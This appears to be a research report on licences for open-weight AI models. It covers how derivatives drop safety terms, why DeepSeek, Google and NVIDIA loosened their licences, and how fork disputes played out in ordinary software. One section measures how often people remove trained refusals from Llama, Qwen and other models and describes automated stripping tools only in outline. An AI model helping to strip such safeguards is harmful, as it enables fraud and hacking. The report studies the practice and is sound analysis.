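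Although 85% of derivatives kept their original licence label, safety terms may survive less often, because that figure covers all licences, including permissive ones that people have little reason to change. Suppose a quarter of the derivatives came from parent models with safety terms, and every change of label happened among them. Then 60% of that group would have lost the original label. The real rate could be much lower, but we can't rule out 60% from an average over all licences.

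The data also include only derivatives whose makers named a parent. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, examined 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the entries for licence and method of reuse were blank. They trained a classifier to fill the gaps from each model's configuration file and tags. With the gaps filled, the share of incompatible licence patterns along lines of descent rose only from 34.8% to 36.8%. In about a fifth of the incompatible cases, the parent had an AI licence with restrictions and the derivative had one without them. Moves from non-commercial to commercial licences were twice as common.

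Filling in the missing licences changed the results very little, which is mildly reassuring. But the classifier learned from models with labels, so it will tend to reproduce the patterns among them. If people who leave the licence blank are also more careless about the original terms, the classifier could miss that.

### What happens in finished software

Safety terms rarely appear in the licences of applications built on the models that carry them. Jewitt and colleagues took about 9,000 popular models from Hugging Face and searched for their names in code on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software. They kept only applications whose code loaded a model rather than just mentioning it, then scanned each application's files for licences. Among applications that used a model with an AI-specific licence, only 0.4% had a licence of that kind themselves. The equivalent figure for copyleft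 licences was 25.3%.

Jewitt and colleagues' rules flag 35.5% of the 362,424 links between models and applications as violations of the model's licence. In 85% of these violations, the model had an AI-specific licence and the application had a permissive one. But the total depends almost entirely on the rules used. The European Commission's licence compatibility tool would flag only 3.2% of links, and a set of rules from an earlier study only 1.1%. Jewitt and colleagues argue, reasonably, that both miss so much because they were built for ordinary software and don't cover bans on particular uses.

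Jewitt and colleagues' own rules may flag too many applications, though. A developer can put an application's code under the MIT licence as long as the application also includes the model's original terms. The researchers looked for several licences in each application, which should catch many such cases, but their scan could miss a link or a short notice. Instead of including a copy of the model, an application may also just have a line of code that downloads it from Hugging Face, which displays the original licence. The licence's wording determines whether this counts as passing on the model, which would require the developer to pass on the bans too.

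Application developers often drop the terms of permissive licences too, even though these contain no safety terms. This is the best evidence against the idea that developers are escaping from safety terms. Permissive licences require only that people keep the licence text and a copyright notice, which takes almost no effort. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8% of models with a permissive label didn't include the licence text. In the rare cases where a model included both the text and a notice, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept the notice.

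Large companies did no better, with only seven of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organisations including both the licence text and a copyright notice. By contrast, 74% of the applications on GitHub included both for their own code. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that the websites' design explains much of the difference. GitHub users normally include a licence file, while Hugging Face users usually just enter a licence name in the model's description.

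So developers lose harmless notices nearly as thoroughly as they lose safety terms. The two figures, 5.75% and 0.4%, measure different things, and the gap between them may partly reflect a dislike of restrictions. But most of the loss would probably happen even without that dislike. Carelessness could also explain some of the drift between models. Laufer and colleagues found that about 30% of derivatives had documentation with wording that suggests software generated it. They favour a different explanation, that a preference for openness outweighs the fear of legal action. Both explanations predict a drift towards MIT and Apache, which are also the licences a careless developer would be most likely to choose.

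### A changed label is not a broken ban

A new label doesn't necessarily remove the old terms. People can't grant rights they don't have, so someone who relabels a Gemma derivative as MIT can't release others from Google's conditions. Sometimes two licences openly apply at once. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has released smaller "distilled" models, made by training existing models on the output of a larger one. According to Chae and colleagues, these are subject to both the MIT licence and the licences of the models DeepSeek started from.

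A changed label also doesn't show how people use the model. A hobbyist who relabels a model that writes poems has probably broken the duty to pass on the bans, even though nobody has used the model for anything harmful, while someone else can leave the label untouched and use the model to harass people. To measure whether the bans work, researchers would need data on use, which hardly anyone has. Labels are better evidence of whether the next user will learn that the bans exist, and those results are discouraging, especially for applications.

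Removing a model's trained refusals is a separate matter again. It changes what the model will do, and it can happen under any licence.

### Why ignore the terms rather than leave?

Even a user who clearly breaks a ban faces little risk of enforcement. No court had tested these clauses when McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025, and they describe tools for detecting violations as severely lacking. A developer that has released a model's weights usually can't see who is running them or why, and can't cut off users as a supplier can cut off customers.

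It is also unclear whether the bans are legally binding. A permissive licence grants permission without the user having to agree to anything. A separate use policy works more like a contract, so the user must have accepted it or at least had proper notice of it. Chae and colleagues point out that US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Qwen's usage policy has an additional weakness because most Qwen models have an Apache 2.0 licence, which grants broad rights with no limits on use and may well override a policy that contradicts it.

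Developers can avoid these problems by writing the bans into the licence itself, as BigScience and Meta did. But a developer can only withhold rights it owns. Copyright requires a human author, and a model's weights come from automated training, so courts may decide that nobody owns a copyright in them. The developer would then have to rely on contract law, and a contract generally binds only the people who accepted it. Someone who downloaded a relabelled derivative from a stranger may never have accepted the developer's terms.

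Courts enforce licences for ordinary code. Jewitt and colleagues cite the US case *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, in which the court treated the conditions of an open-source licence as enforceable under copyright law. In 2024 a French appeal court awarded substantial damages in a similar dispute involving the telecoms company Orange. These cases give a large company some reason for caution, but they concern human-written code, which copyright clearly covers.

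Enforcement determines whether we should expect companies that reject safety terms to ignore them or switch models. Suppose a company has built a product on a model with safety terms. Complying would cost it 10 in lost customers, switching to a permissively licensed model would cost 15, and losing a lawsuit would cost 200. If the chance of losing a lawsuit is 1%, ignoring the terms has an expected cost of only 2, so a company that cares only about money will ignore them. If the chance rises above 5%, it will comply.

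If a better permissive model cuts the cost of switching from 15 to 4, the company still does best by ignoring the terms when the risk is 1%. It switches only if the risk rises above 2%.

| Chance of losing a lawsuit | Expected cost of ignoring the terms | If switching costs 15 | If switching costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | Ignores | Ignores |
| 3% | 6 | Ignores | Switches |
| 6% | 12 | Complies | Switches |

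If few users abandon models with safety terms, that may be because they ignore the terms, not because they find them easy to follow. Stricter enforcement could then make more users comply but also make more leave, and the balance would depend on how good the permissive alternatives are.

The same reasoning suggests that the users who leave openly won't be typical. A hobbyist has almost nothing to lose in court and can ignore the terms indefinitely. A large company has money worth suing for, and its lawyers read licences before its engineers build anything, so it is more likely to comply or switch to another model. If we counted only visible departures, large and capable companies could look the most hostile to safety terms, even if small developers broke them far more often.

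## Why did leading open-weight developers drop safety terms from their licences?

DeepSeek removed the safety terms from its licence in January 2025, NVIDIA did the same for its Nemotron models in December 2025, and Google followed with Gemma 4 in April 2026. All three companies had written the terms themselves. If the companies dropped them because users were leaving, that would be some evidence that safety terms drive users away.

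### What changed in the licences

DeepSeek (2023) adapted the licence for its early models from OpenRAIL, a family of responsible-AI licences. The licence forbade eleven kinds of use, including any military use and fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights. In January 2025, DeepSeek (2025) released its R1 reasoning model under the permissive MIT licence. The company explained in its press release that non-standard licences may increase the "cognitive burden" on developers (translated in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the same switch for an updated DeepSeek-V3 that March.

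Google's rules for Gemma were stricter. The *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (February 2024) bans malware, scams, sexual content and attempts to get around safety filters, among other things. The *Gemma Terms of Use* allow Google to end the agreement after any breach, and the user must then delete every copy of the model and its derivatives. Those terms still cover the older models, but Gemma 4 has an Apache 2.0 licence. Google's announcement, *Gemma 4* (2026), gives clarity as one reason for the change and says developers no longer need to "navigate prescriptive terms of service".

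NVIDIA loosened its terms in steps. Its April 2025 licence automatically ended the rights of any user who disabled a model's safety guardrail or made it less effective. A company that trained a model further and accidentally weakened its refusals could have lost its rights without knowing. In October, NVIDIA added an exception for users who put in a "substantially similar" guardrail suited to their purpose. In December, NVIDIA (2025) left both the guardrail clause and the duty to follow its "Trustworthy AI" terms out of a new licence for its Nemotron language models. By April 2026, it had a general licence for open models with almost the same text (NVIDIA, 2026).

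The last step was a move to a shared licence called OpenMDW-1.1. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports open-source software, released it in May and announced that NVIDIA would use it for future models. An NVIDIA vice president said this would help establish "a simpler, more consistent standard". The first Nemotron model under the licence came out on 4 June, according to Digital Applied's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Users may do anything with such a model as long as they keep the licence text and notices when they share it, and don't sue anyone for patent or copyright infringement over it.

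Other leading developers had few safety terms to drop. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 from the start. Alibaba uses the same licence for most Qwen models and keeps its usage policy in a separate document. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), written for Kimi K2, adds only one condition to the ordinary MIT text, a commercial requirement that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the name "Kimi K2" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

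Moonshot has since tightened its commercial terms. Companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in annual revenue now need a separate agreement to use Kimi K3 commercially. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, described Kimi K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3 and expected it to become the strongest open-weight model. K3.1 Pro probably has similar terms. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the model's release in November.

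| Developer | Earlier terms | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | October 2023: eleven banned uses, which also bind derivatives | January 2025: MIT |
| Google (Gemma) | February 2024: prohibited-use policy, which also binds derivatives | April 2026: Apache 2.0 |
| NVIDIA (Nemotron) | April 2025: rights end if a user weakens a guardrail. October 2025: a similar replacement is allowed | December 2025: no safety terms. June 2026: OpenMDW-1.1 |
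| OpenAI (gpt-oss) | None | 2025: Apache 2.0 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Apache 2.0 for most models, with a separate usage policy | November 2026: Qwen4-Max, no weights released |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | July 2025: MIT, but the largest products must credit Kimi | July 2026: large resellers need a separate agreement |
| Meta (Llama) | 2023 onwards: own licence with banned uses | Closed models after Llama 4 |

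### Did users leave first?

The best evidence on timing is *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which covers about 1,500 open language models from November 2023 to March 2026. Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, nearly five months before NVIDIA dropped its safety terms and eight months before Google did. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models.

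By the time Google and NVIDIA loosened their licences, most developers adapting open models had already chosen Qwen, whose licences are mostly permissive. Qwen's share of new derivative models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11%.

DeepSeek doesn't fit this pattern, because it adopted the MIT licence before Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads. In March 2025, two months after DeepSeek's licence change, American models still had 177 million downloads, compared with 97 million for Chinese models.

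Even for Google and NVIDIA, the timing doesn't show that users were avoiding safety terms, because the previous shift was towards a licence that had them. At the end of 2023 the French company Mistral had 57% of new derivatives, and its most popular models carried an Apache 2.0 licence. Within a year developers had moved to Llama, whose licence bans a list of uses. If safety terms mattered a lot to these developers, Llama should have struggled to overtake Mistral.

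Models with safety terms also kept many of their users. Llama 3.1 8B was still the most downloaded model of its size in May 2026, with 152 million downloads. Gemma, which was under its old terms throughout, held about 10% of new derivatives from May 2025 to March 2026. That is far behind Qwen, but Lambert and Brand note that only Qwen, Llama and Gemma had shares that large.

Quality is a simpler explanation for the move to Chinese models. The best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in a public chatbot ranking in December 2024. Lambert and Brand argue that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because people choose the best model by default. Qwen also comes in many sizes, and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of downloads. A company that switched from Llama to Qwen in 2025 got a different licence, but may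 also have got a better model in a more convenient size.

Use through online services changed even faster. On OpenRouter, a platform that gives customers access to many companies' models, Meta's share of open-model use fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August, though the data cover only each month's ten most used open models, so Meta probably still had some users. Customers there pay for each request and can switch models easily. Better rival models can explain such a sudden fall, but Meta's licence hardly can, because it hadn't changed.

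A permissive licence doesn't guarantee that a model will attract users. Lambert and Brand compare each new model's downloads with those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. Among models released under permissive terms, the larger gpt-oss model had 19 times as many downloads as the benchmark after a week, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 times as many. But DeepSeek-V3.2, released after the company had adopted the MIT licence for all its models, stayed below the benchmark throughout. Nemotron 3 Super was also the fastest model in its size class, according to *Open-Source Speed Demon*, so its success can't be credited to the new licence alone.

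Gemma 4 may eventually provide a better test, since Google changed the licence of an established model family. Researchers could compare its downloads with those of Gemma 3 the same length of time after release, although they would have to account for any improvement in the model.

### Rivals, lawyers and enforcement

Competition could have influenced Google and NVIDIA even if few users had left because of the safety terms. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its Nemotron 3.5 Lightning model solved 52% of the problems in a standard coding test, compared with 70% for a Qwen model of similar size. A guardrail clause would have given customers one more reason to choose Qwen.

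Dropping the clause fits Lerner and Tirole's model, in which weaker owners make larger concessions. Moonshot also fits the model, since it added conditions as its models became more popular. DeepSeek fits less clearly, because it had one of the strongest open models when it dropped its bans. However, it had far fewer users than Meta, so it may have seen itself as a challenger.

None of the three companies named Chinese competition as its reason. They all talked about simplicity, which suggests that customers' lawyers may have played a part. A standard licence saves a legal department from reading a new document for every model. A vague clause creates work even for a company with no harmful plans, because its lawyers have to ask, for example, who decides whether a replacement guardrail is "substantially similar".

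But dislike of custom terms can't fully explain NVIDIA's decision. The company removed the guardrail clause in December 2025 but kept writing its own licences for months. If it had only wanted standard text, it would probably have dropped the custom licence at the same time as the safety terms. DeepSeek, likewise, could have replaced its custom licence with a standard responsible-AI licence, which would have kept most of the bans.

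The history of OpenMDW also shows which conditions corporate lawyers will accept. In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) submitted the licence to the Open Source Initiative, the body that decides which licences count as open source. Dolan explains that version 1.1 made only one substantive change to version 1.0, based on feedback from corporate legal teams. Users already lost their rights under the licence if they sued over patents, and now they also lose them if they sue over copyright. All the NVIDIA licences described above, including those with no safety terms, already had a clause covering both. So NVIDIA kept a condition that protects suppliers from lawsuits when it dropped those that protect the public from misuse.

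Developers may also have dropped safety terms so that they could call their models "open source". The Open Source Initiative's definition doesn't allow a licence to discriminate against any field of endeavour, so a licence that bans military use, for example, doesn't qualify. A developer that wants the label has to give up safety terms in its licence, however easy they are to follow. Google stresses in its announcement that Gemma 4 is the first Gemma release under a licence the Initiative has approved. Moonshot made the opposite choice with K3, which Willison notes it calls "open weight".

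Lack of enforcement probably made all these decisions easier. Google's old terms reserved the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", which has little practical effect once people have downloaded the weights. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that strict enforcement may have downsides too.

Suppose 1,000 companies are considering a model and ten of them intend to misuse it. If a ban on misuse puts off 5% of the honest companies and one of the ten others, the developer loses about 50 honest customers to stop one abuser, and most of the benefit goes to people who never use the model. Even so, weak enforcement doesn't explain why developers dropped the bans when they did, because enforcement was just as weak when they first wrote them.

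Competition best explains when Google and NVIDIA changed their licences, and weak enforcement helps explain why they gave up safety terms in particular. There is less evidence about DeepSeek, which said that a standard licence is easier for developers. That explanation may be largely right.

### Some developers took more control

Competition alone does not explain why developers loosened their terms. Rather than do the same, Meta and Alibaba have kept some of their best models closed, which gives a developer far more control over its users than any licence does.

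Use of Meta's models on OpenRouter had already collapsed by August 2025, and their downloads levelled off after Llama 4. Meta could have tried to win users back with a permissive licence, as Google did. Instead it turned to closed models, giving up the users who want to run a model themselves, but it no longer had to let other companies sell access to its best models.

Alibaba was in a much stronger position when it closed its top model. Qwen was the most downloaded open model family when the company launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported. Interconnected had already described how Alibaba was experimenting with offering its most advanced model only through its own cloud, which brings in revenue and gets customers used to the platform. Alibaba can do this because it owns a large cloud business. Moonshot also began with a closed model, but the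 model attracted so few users that the company switched to open weights.

Kimi K3's licence is a compromise between the two approaches. Anyone can download the model, but large resellers need a deal with Moonshot. According to Interconnected, nearly all cloud platforms that resell models earn enough to need one. Yet OpenRouter was already offering K3 from seven providers when Willison wrote about the release of its weights. Large companies will evidently accept a custom licence when they want the model enough.

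Moonshot can enforce this term more easily than a ban on harmful use, because resellers advertise what they sell. But Interconnected argues that contracts with US companies would make it easier for the US government to restrict Kimi, since the government has clearer powers over business deals than over free downloads.

Google and OpenAI also keep their strongest models closed. Gemma 4 has at most 31 billion parameters, and Google sells access to its much more capable Gemini models separately. We can therefore infer little from Gemma's looser licence about whether Google would accept safety terms on its best models. DeepSeek and Moonshot are more relevant here because they release the weights of their flagship models. A developer that chooses a permissive licence may still care about misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that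 Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data.

### Defection or pressure from users?

These cases look more like developers responding to pressure from users than developers leaving to avoid safety terms. Google, NVIDIA and DeepSeek changed their own licences, which they were free to do at any time. The developers who could have left over the terms were their users, some of whom are themselves among the most capable AI companies.

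Those users had a reason to avoid models like Gemma. The old Gemma terms apply to any model trained on Gemma's output to perform similarly. A company that trained such a model would have had to attach Google's bans to it and require customers to follow them. DeepSeek's 2023 licence had a similar rule.

NVIDIA seems to pay attention to such rules when choosing models to learn from. It used "open source permissive models" such as gpt-oss to create training data for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, and kept only data that complied with the relevant licences. This is the clearest sign that a leading developer takes licences into account, but it doesn't show that NVIDIA rejected a better model because of its safety terms. NVIDIA may also have been avoiding commercial limits.

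DeepSeek was willing to build on a model with safety terms in the same month that it dropped the bans from its own licence. Some of its distilled R1 models started from Llama, and Modular lists the Llama 3 licence for these and Apache 2.0 for those based on Qwen. By May 2026 the 32-billion-parameter Qwen version had 24.7 million downloads and the 70-billion-parameter Llama version had 4.6 million. The Qwen version is less than half the size and so much cheaper to run, which could explain the gap even if the licence had no effect.

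## Do stricter models lose more of their descendants to versions without safeguards?

As a safeguard beyond the licence, most major developers train their open-weight models to refuse harmful requests. A safety-stripped derivative is a version of a model from which someone has deliberately removed these refusals.

If strict terms push people to escape them, people might remove safeguards as well as change licences. In that case, versions without safeguards should make up a larger share of the derivatives of Meta's Llama, whose licence forbids many uses, than of Alibaba's Qwen, whose licence mostly doesn't.

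### How many stripped models there are

The most detailed count comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the firm 10a Labs covering January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers searched public repositories for 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and collected everything that 15 known producers had published. OpenAI's GPT-5 then classified the 17,727 candidates and rejected about 30% as irrelevant.

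Of the 12,360 repositories left, 3,471 were original stripped models and 8,164 were repackaged copies, usually compressed to run on ordinary computers. The rest were 547 merged models and 178 datasets. Each original had an average of 2.4 copies, mostly made by other people, since only 24% of producers also repackage models. If Meta ended one producer's licence and had the original taken down, the copies would still be available.

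Nobody checked GPT-5's output by hand, so the error rate is unknown. A keyword search finds only models whose makers advertise the modifications. But the labels do seem to reflect a difference in behavior. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, gave 50 prompts, nearly all of them plain unsafe requests, to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied 80.0% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones.

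By September 2025, Sokhansanj's own search had found 8,608 repositories of models with their safeguards removed, well under 1% of the more than 2 million models on the site hosting them. However, many of the other models sort text or recognise images and have no refusals to remove. The stripped models had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total, not much more than the 38.4 million of a single popular Qwen model.

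### Comparing Llama with Qwen

10a Labs traced 57% of the repositories to Western models and 38% to Chinese ones. Llama accounts for 52% of the Western repositories whose base model the researchers could identify, and Qwen accounts for 80% of the Chinese group. Multiplying these shares gives each family about 30% of all stripped repositories, or roughly 3,700 each.

Llama and Qwen models have very different terms. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 bans malware, weapons development, military uses and much else, but has no clause against removing the model's safeguards. Meta had added one by Llama 4, according to the policy text in the licence database ScanCode LicenseDB. Alibaba usually releases Qwen models under the Apache 2.0 licence. Two Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 billion and 72 billion parameters, were exceptions, but *More, Better Open Source Options* describes their restrictions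 as limits on commercial use.

Equal shares might suggest that the licence makes no difference. But Qwen has far more derivatives, so the same number of stripped models is a much smaller fraction of its lineage. To compare the families fairly, we need a rate:

stripping rate = stripped repositories ÷ all derivatives

Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports over 113,000 models built on Qwen by mid-2025, compared with 27,000 built on Llama. A later Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448 for Qwen, 4.7 times the Llama figure. Lambert and Brand had recorded 942 million downloads for Qwen and 476 million for Llama by March 2026.

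| Measure of popularity | Llama | Qwen | Llama's rate compared with Qwen's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives, mid-2025 | 27,000 (13.7% stripped) | 113,000 (3.3% stripped) | 4.2 times |
| Derivatives, mid-2026 | About 32,200 (11.5% stripped) | 151,448 (2.4% stripped) | 4.7 times |
| Downloads to March 2026 | 476 million (7.8 stripped repositories per million) | 942 million (3.9 per million) | 2.0 times |

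On every measure, people remove safeguards from Llama more often than from Qwen, which is consistent with the objection to strict terms. The gap is even larger in Sokhansanj's data, at more than tenfold, but that search used only English keywords and went back to 2023, before Qwen became popular.

The size of the gap is very uncertain. Hugging Face (2026) counts 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 if it includes every model tagged with the name, and Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were more than 300,000. Such counts usually include adapters, small add-on files that adjust a model for one task. If, for example, adapters made up 70% of Qwen's derivatives but only 35% of Llama's, leaving them out would cut a 4.7-fold gap to about 2.2-fold.

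Both families' totals also cover more than two years, and Llama was most popular early in that period. Looking only at recent models avoids some of this problem. Chinese models were the base for 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, according to Lambert and Brand, while 10a Labs found that Chinese models' share of new stripped repositories had stayed between 43% and 51% since mid-2025. By that comparison, people strip Western models at two to three times the rate of Chinese ones. The two sources count differently, though, because Lambert and Brand leave out many repackaged copies that 10a Labs includes.

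### Is the licence responsible?

Mistral is a useful test because it is a Western family whose most popular models have a permissive licence. It accounts for 15% of the Western group's stripped repositories, or roughly 1,060. Its models had 124 million downloads by January 2026, and all European models together had 163 million by March, so Mistral has between 6.5 and 8.5 stripped repositories per million downloads. That is about the same rate as Llama's and roughly twice Qwen's.

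So a permissive licence didn't protect Mistral. Like Llama, it was a standard choice for people adapting models before Qwen took over. Early users of both may have been more interested in chatbots without limits than the people who now use Qwen in companies and automated systems, although nobody seems to have measured this.

Google's Gemma had stricter terms than Mistral throughout this period, including a ban on getting around safety filters. If strict terms caused stripping, Gemma should be heavily over-represented among stripped models. It accounts for about 10% of stripped repositories in the 10a Labs data, and for roughly the same share of new derivatives from May 2025 to March 2026. The periods don't match exactly, but there is no sign of a large excess. In Sokhansanj's data, Gemma's share rose from 4.2% before March 2025 to 11.9% afterwards, although Google's ban was in place well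 before the rise. Sokhansanj attributes the rise to Google offering Gemma in several sizes, which suited different computers.

Removing a model's refusals doesn't release anyone from its licence. A person who removes them from a Llama model and uses it to write malware is still breaking Meta's rules, and with Llama 4 the removal itself also breaks the rules. The licence therefore gives people a reason to choose another model, but little reason to remove this one's refusals.

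The strictness of the training is a more plausible cause. Someone who keeps running into refusals has an obvious reason to remove them, even if the licence is Apache 2.0. The developer of one stripping tool objected to safeguards directly, telling NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, creating a "stifling intellectual climate". To find out how common this objection is, researchers would need to compare how often each model family refuses requests with how often people strip its safeguards, and neither 10a Labs nor Sokhansanj does this.

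People who strip safeguards from models don't seem to choose them by licence. One leading producer takes 61% of its base models from Chinese families, while two others take 83% and 69% from Western ones. 10a Labs concludes that producers use Qwen mainly because it is widely available. This fits the rise in Chinese models' share of new stripped repositories, from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, because Qwen also became the most common base for derivatives of every kind in that period.

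### What happened when stripping became easier

Until November 2025, stripping a model of its safeguards generally took some knowledge of how language models work internally. New software then automated most of the job. People published about 89 original stripped models a month in the 22 months before the change, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

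Stricter licences can't explain this jump. NVIDIA, for example, was loosening its terms at the time. People will remove a model's refusals if the result is worth more to them than the effort and the legal risk. Licence terms affect only the legal risk, which was already close to zero for a hobbyist. Automation reduced the effort, and the number of models released without refusals rose almost at once.

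The new software doesn't account for all the increase. It produced about 54% of originals in early 2026. If that share held throughout the later period, other methods produced about 155 models a month, compared with the earlier average of 89. Part of the growth may be due to more people using open models, or more base models to choose from. Sokhansanj noticed earlier waves of stripping after popular models came out, and slower growth when there were fewer notable releases.

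Skill seems to have been a bigger obstacle than money. Sokhansanj cites a team that removed most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200 with 2024 technology. The head of an AI security company told NPR that the work used to require a senior data scientist, but anyone with a laptop costing about $400 can now do it. NPR also reported a count of more than 6,000 models stripped of safeguards by one common method, up from about 600 in 2024. That total probably includes many repackaged copies, so it isn't comparable with the 3,471 originals.

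Ease of installation also matters to users. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects that use, recommend or default to models stripped of safeguards. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to 140–188 a month in late 2025. The growth began to speed up in mid-2025, as stripped models were becoming easier to install but before their number surged. If a shortage of stripped models had been holding these projects back, the surge should have come first.

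A developer worried about people stripping its safeguards would therefore probably achieve more by making that harder or less rewarding than by relaxing its licence. Microsoft's Phi models may be an example. Their share of stripped models in Sokhansanj's data fell from 3.5% to 1.4%, and Sokhansanj suggests that their specialised training made the safeguards harder to remove, though people may simply have lost interest in Phi. Removing dangerous knowledge before release may be more reliable, because *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that filtering harmful topics from training data prevents misuse more robustly.

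### Who strips models?

In the 10a Labs data, 61% of the producers of stripped models had published only one, while 22 accounts made 31% of the originals. Repackaging is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the copies. Sokhansanj concludes from repository names that most providers are individuals or small teams.

They also work mainly with small models. About 41% of the entries in the 10a Labs data have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a good home computer. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data was 8.1 billion parameters, while the strongest open-weight models have a trillion or more. Small models are easier to modify and run, so this pattern again fits an explanation based on cost.

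Companies sometimes take part in removing safeguards. 10a Labs describes one that sells access to AI models and commissioned an established producer to strip the safeguards from a Mistral model. Other people then made 73 copies of the stripped version. The company was responding to demand for models without refusals, but it isn't a leading developer, and the original model had few licence restrictions to escape.

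People use stripped models for different reasons. 10a Labs classified 25% of the 1,643 software projects as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as fraud or hacking, and the other 75% as ambiguous. Some uses are legitimate, such as security research or, according to a scientist NPR interviewed, police simulations of terrorist attacks. The percentages are shares of projects, not users, and one popular project may have more users than hundreds of abandoned ones.

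Download figures also don't measure how many people use a model, since a company can download it once and serve thousands of customers. These counts would also miss any safeguards that leading developers remove privately. But these developers have little need for public versions without safeguards, because a company that can train a frontier model can also train one without refusals. The more relevant choice for them is whether to build on a restricted model at all.

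## When has a stricter licence or model led its users to fork or leave?

Users who dislike new terms can switch to a rival or keep using an older version. The best records of this come from ordinary software, because open-source projects publish every change to their code and who made it. The best-known software disputes were all about credit or money, so they are better evidence of how forks work than of how people react to safety terms.

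### XFree86 and one sentence of credit

In 2003, nearly every Linux computer used XFree86 to draw its windows and graphics. The software had a permissive licence until January 2004, when the project's president, David Dawes, announced a new one. The new licence required anyone distributing the software to include a sentence crediting the XFree86 Project and its contributors, either in the user documentation or in the software itself (SPDX, *XFree86 License 1.1*).

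The sentence took almost no effort to print, but it caused a legal problem. Much Linux software uses the GPL, a copyleft licence that doesn't let people add further conditions. The Free Software Foundation, which wrote the GPL, considered the new licence incompatible with the GPL version then in use. Linux Today's *XFree86 License Causes Distros to Rethink Plans* reported that developers at Mandrake, Red Hat, Debian and Gentoo, which all package Linux for users, planned to stay with the previous version of XFree86. One Debian developer wrote that Debian wouldn't ship anything under the new licence, "full stop".

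The newly formed X.Org Foundation released its own version of XFree86 on 6 April, about ten weeks after Dawes's announcement. The foundation started from the last test version before the licence change and left out every file under the new licence. Red Hat, SuSE and Debian endorsed the release, and the foundation's sponsors included IBM, Sun and HP, according to *With Release, X.Org Seals Fate of XFree86* (Internet News, 2004). By July, XFree86 had been "abandoned by nearly all" (Wheeler, *The Cautionary Tale of XFree86*, 2004). Its last release came out in 2008.

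The clause triggered this collapse, but developers had already been leaving for months. In 2003, XFree86 expelled a prominent developer, Keith Packard, from its core team after accusing him of planning a fork. Many others then moved to the projects that became X.Org, and the core team disbanded before the licence changed. Debian's leader told Internet News that XFree86 had refused to change how it worked, and that most vendors decided "enough is enough" when the new licence came out.

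Dawes complained that the same distributors had shipped other software under similar or more onerous licences for years. If so, a better-liked project might have survived the same clause. But anger about how XFree86 was run hadn't been enough to sustain an earlier fork, Xouvert, which began in August 2003 and never released anything. The licence gave the large distributors a reason to move at the same time.

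### Three disputes about money

Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis each paid for much of the work on a popular open-source product that other companies could sell without paying them. Elastic and Redis complained mainly about cloud providers such as Amazon. All three switched to licences that restricted competing commercial use, and each soon faced a fork.

| Original and fork | Licence change | Time until the fork | Main backers of the fork | Did the owner relent? |
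|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, OpenSearch | February 2021 | Ten weeks | Amazon | Yes, after three and a half years |
| Terraform, OpenTofu | August 2023 | 15 days | Spacelift, Env0, Scalr and other companies | Not in the first year |
| Redis, Valkey | March 2024 | Eight days | Amazon, Google, Alibaba, Ericsson, Huawei, Tencent | Yes, after just over a year |

The share of contributors who left depended on whether the project had many outside contributors. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, compared who wrote the code before and after each licence change. In both periods, Elastic's employees wrote at least 95% of the new lines in Elasticsearch, and HashiCorp's wrote at least 90% in Terraform. OpenSearch, the Elasticsearch fork, began with nine people who had worked on Elasticsearch in the year before the change, five of them Amazon employees. None of the contributors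 to OpenTofu, the Terraform fork, had worked on Terraform.

Redis relied much more on outside contributors. In the year before its licence change, 12 regular contributors from outside the company made 54% of all commits (recorded changes to the code), while the company's own regular contributors made 28%. In the six months after the change, no outside contributor made five or more commits. The Valkey fork had 29 regular contributors in its first six months, 18 of whom had worked on Redis.

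*Community Erosion Post License Change* (Visser, 2025) gives a lower figure than Foster's, with nine of 24 contributors leaving Redis. The 24 may include Redis employees, who had no reason to leave. Visser published the analysis through Percona, a company that contributes to Valkey, so any bias would probably have made the figure higher.

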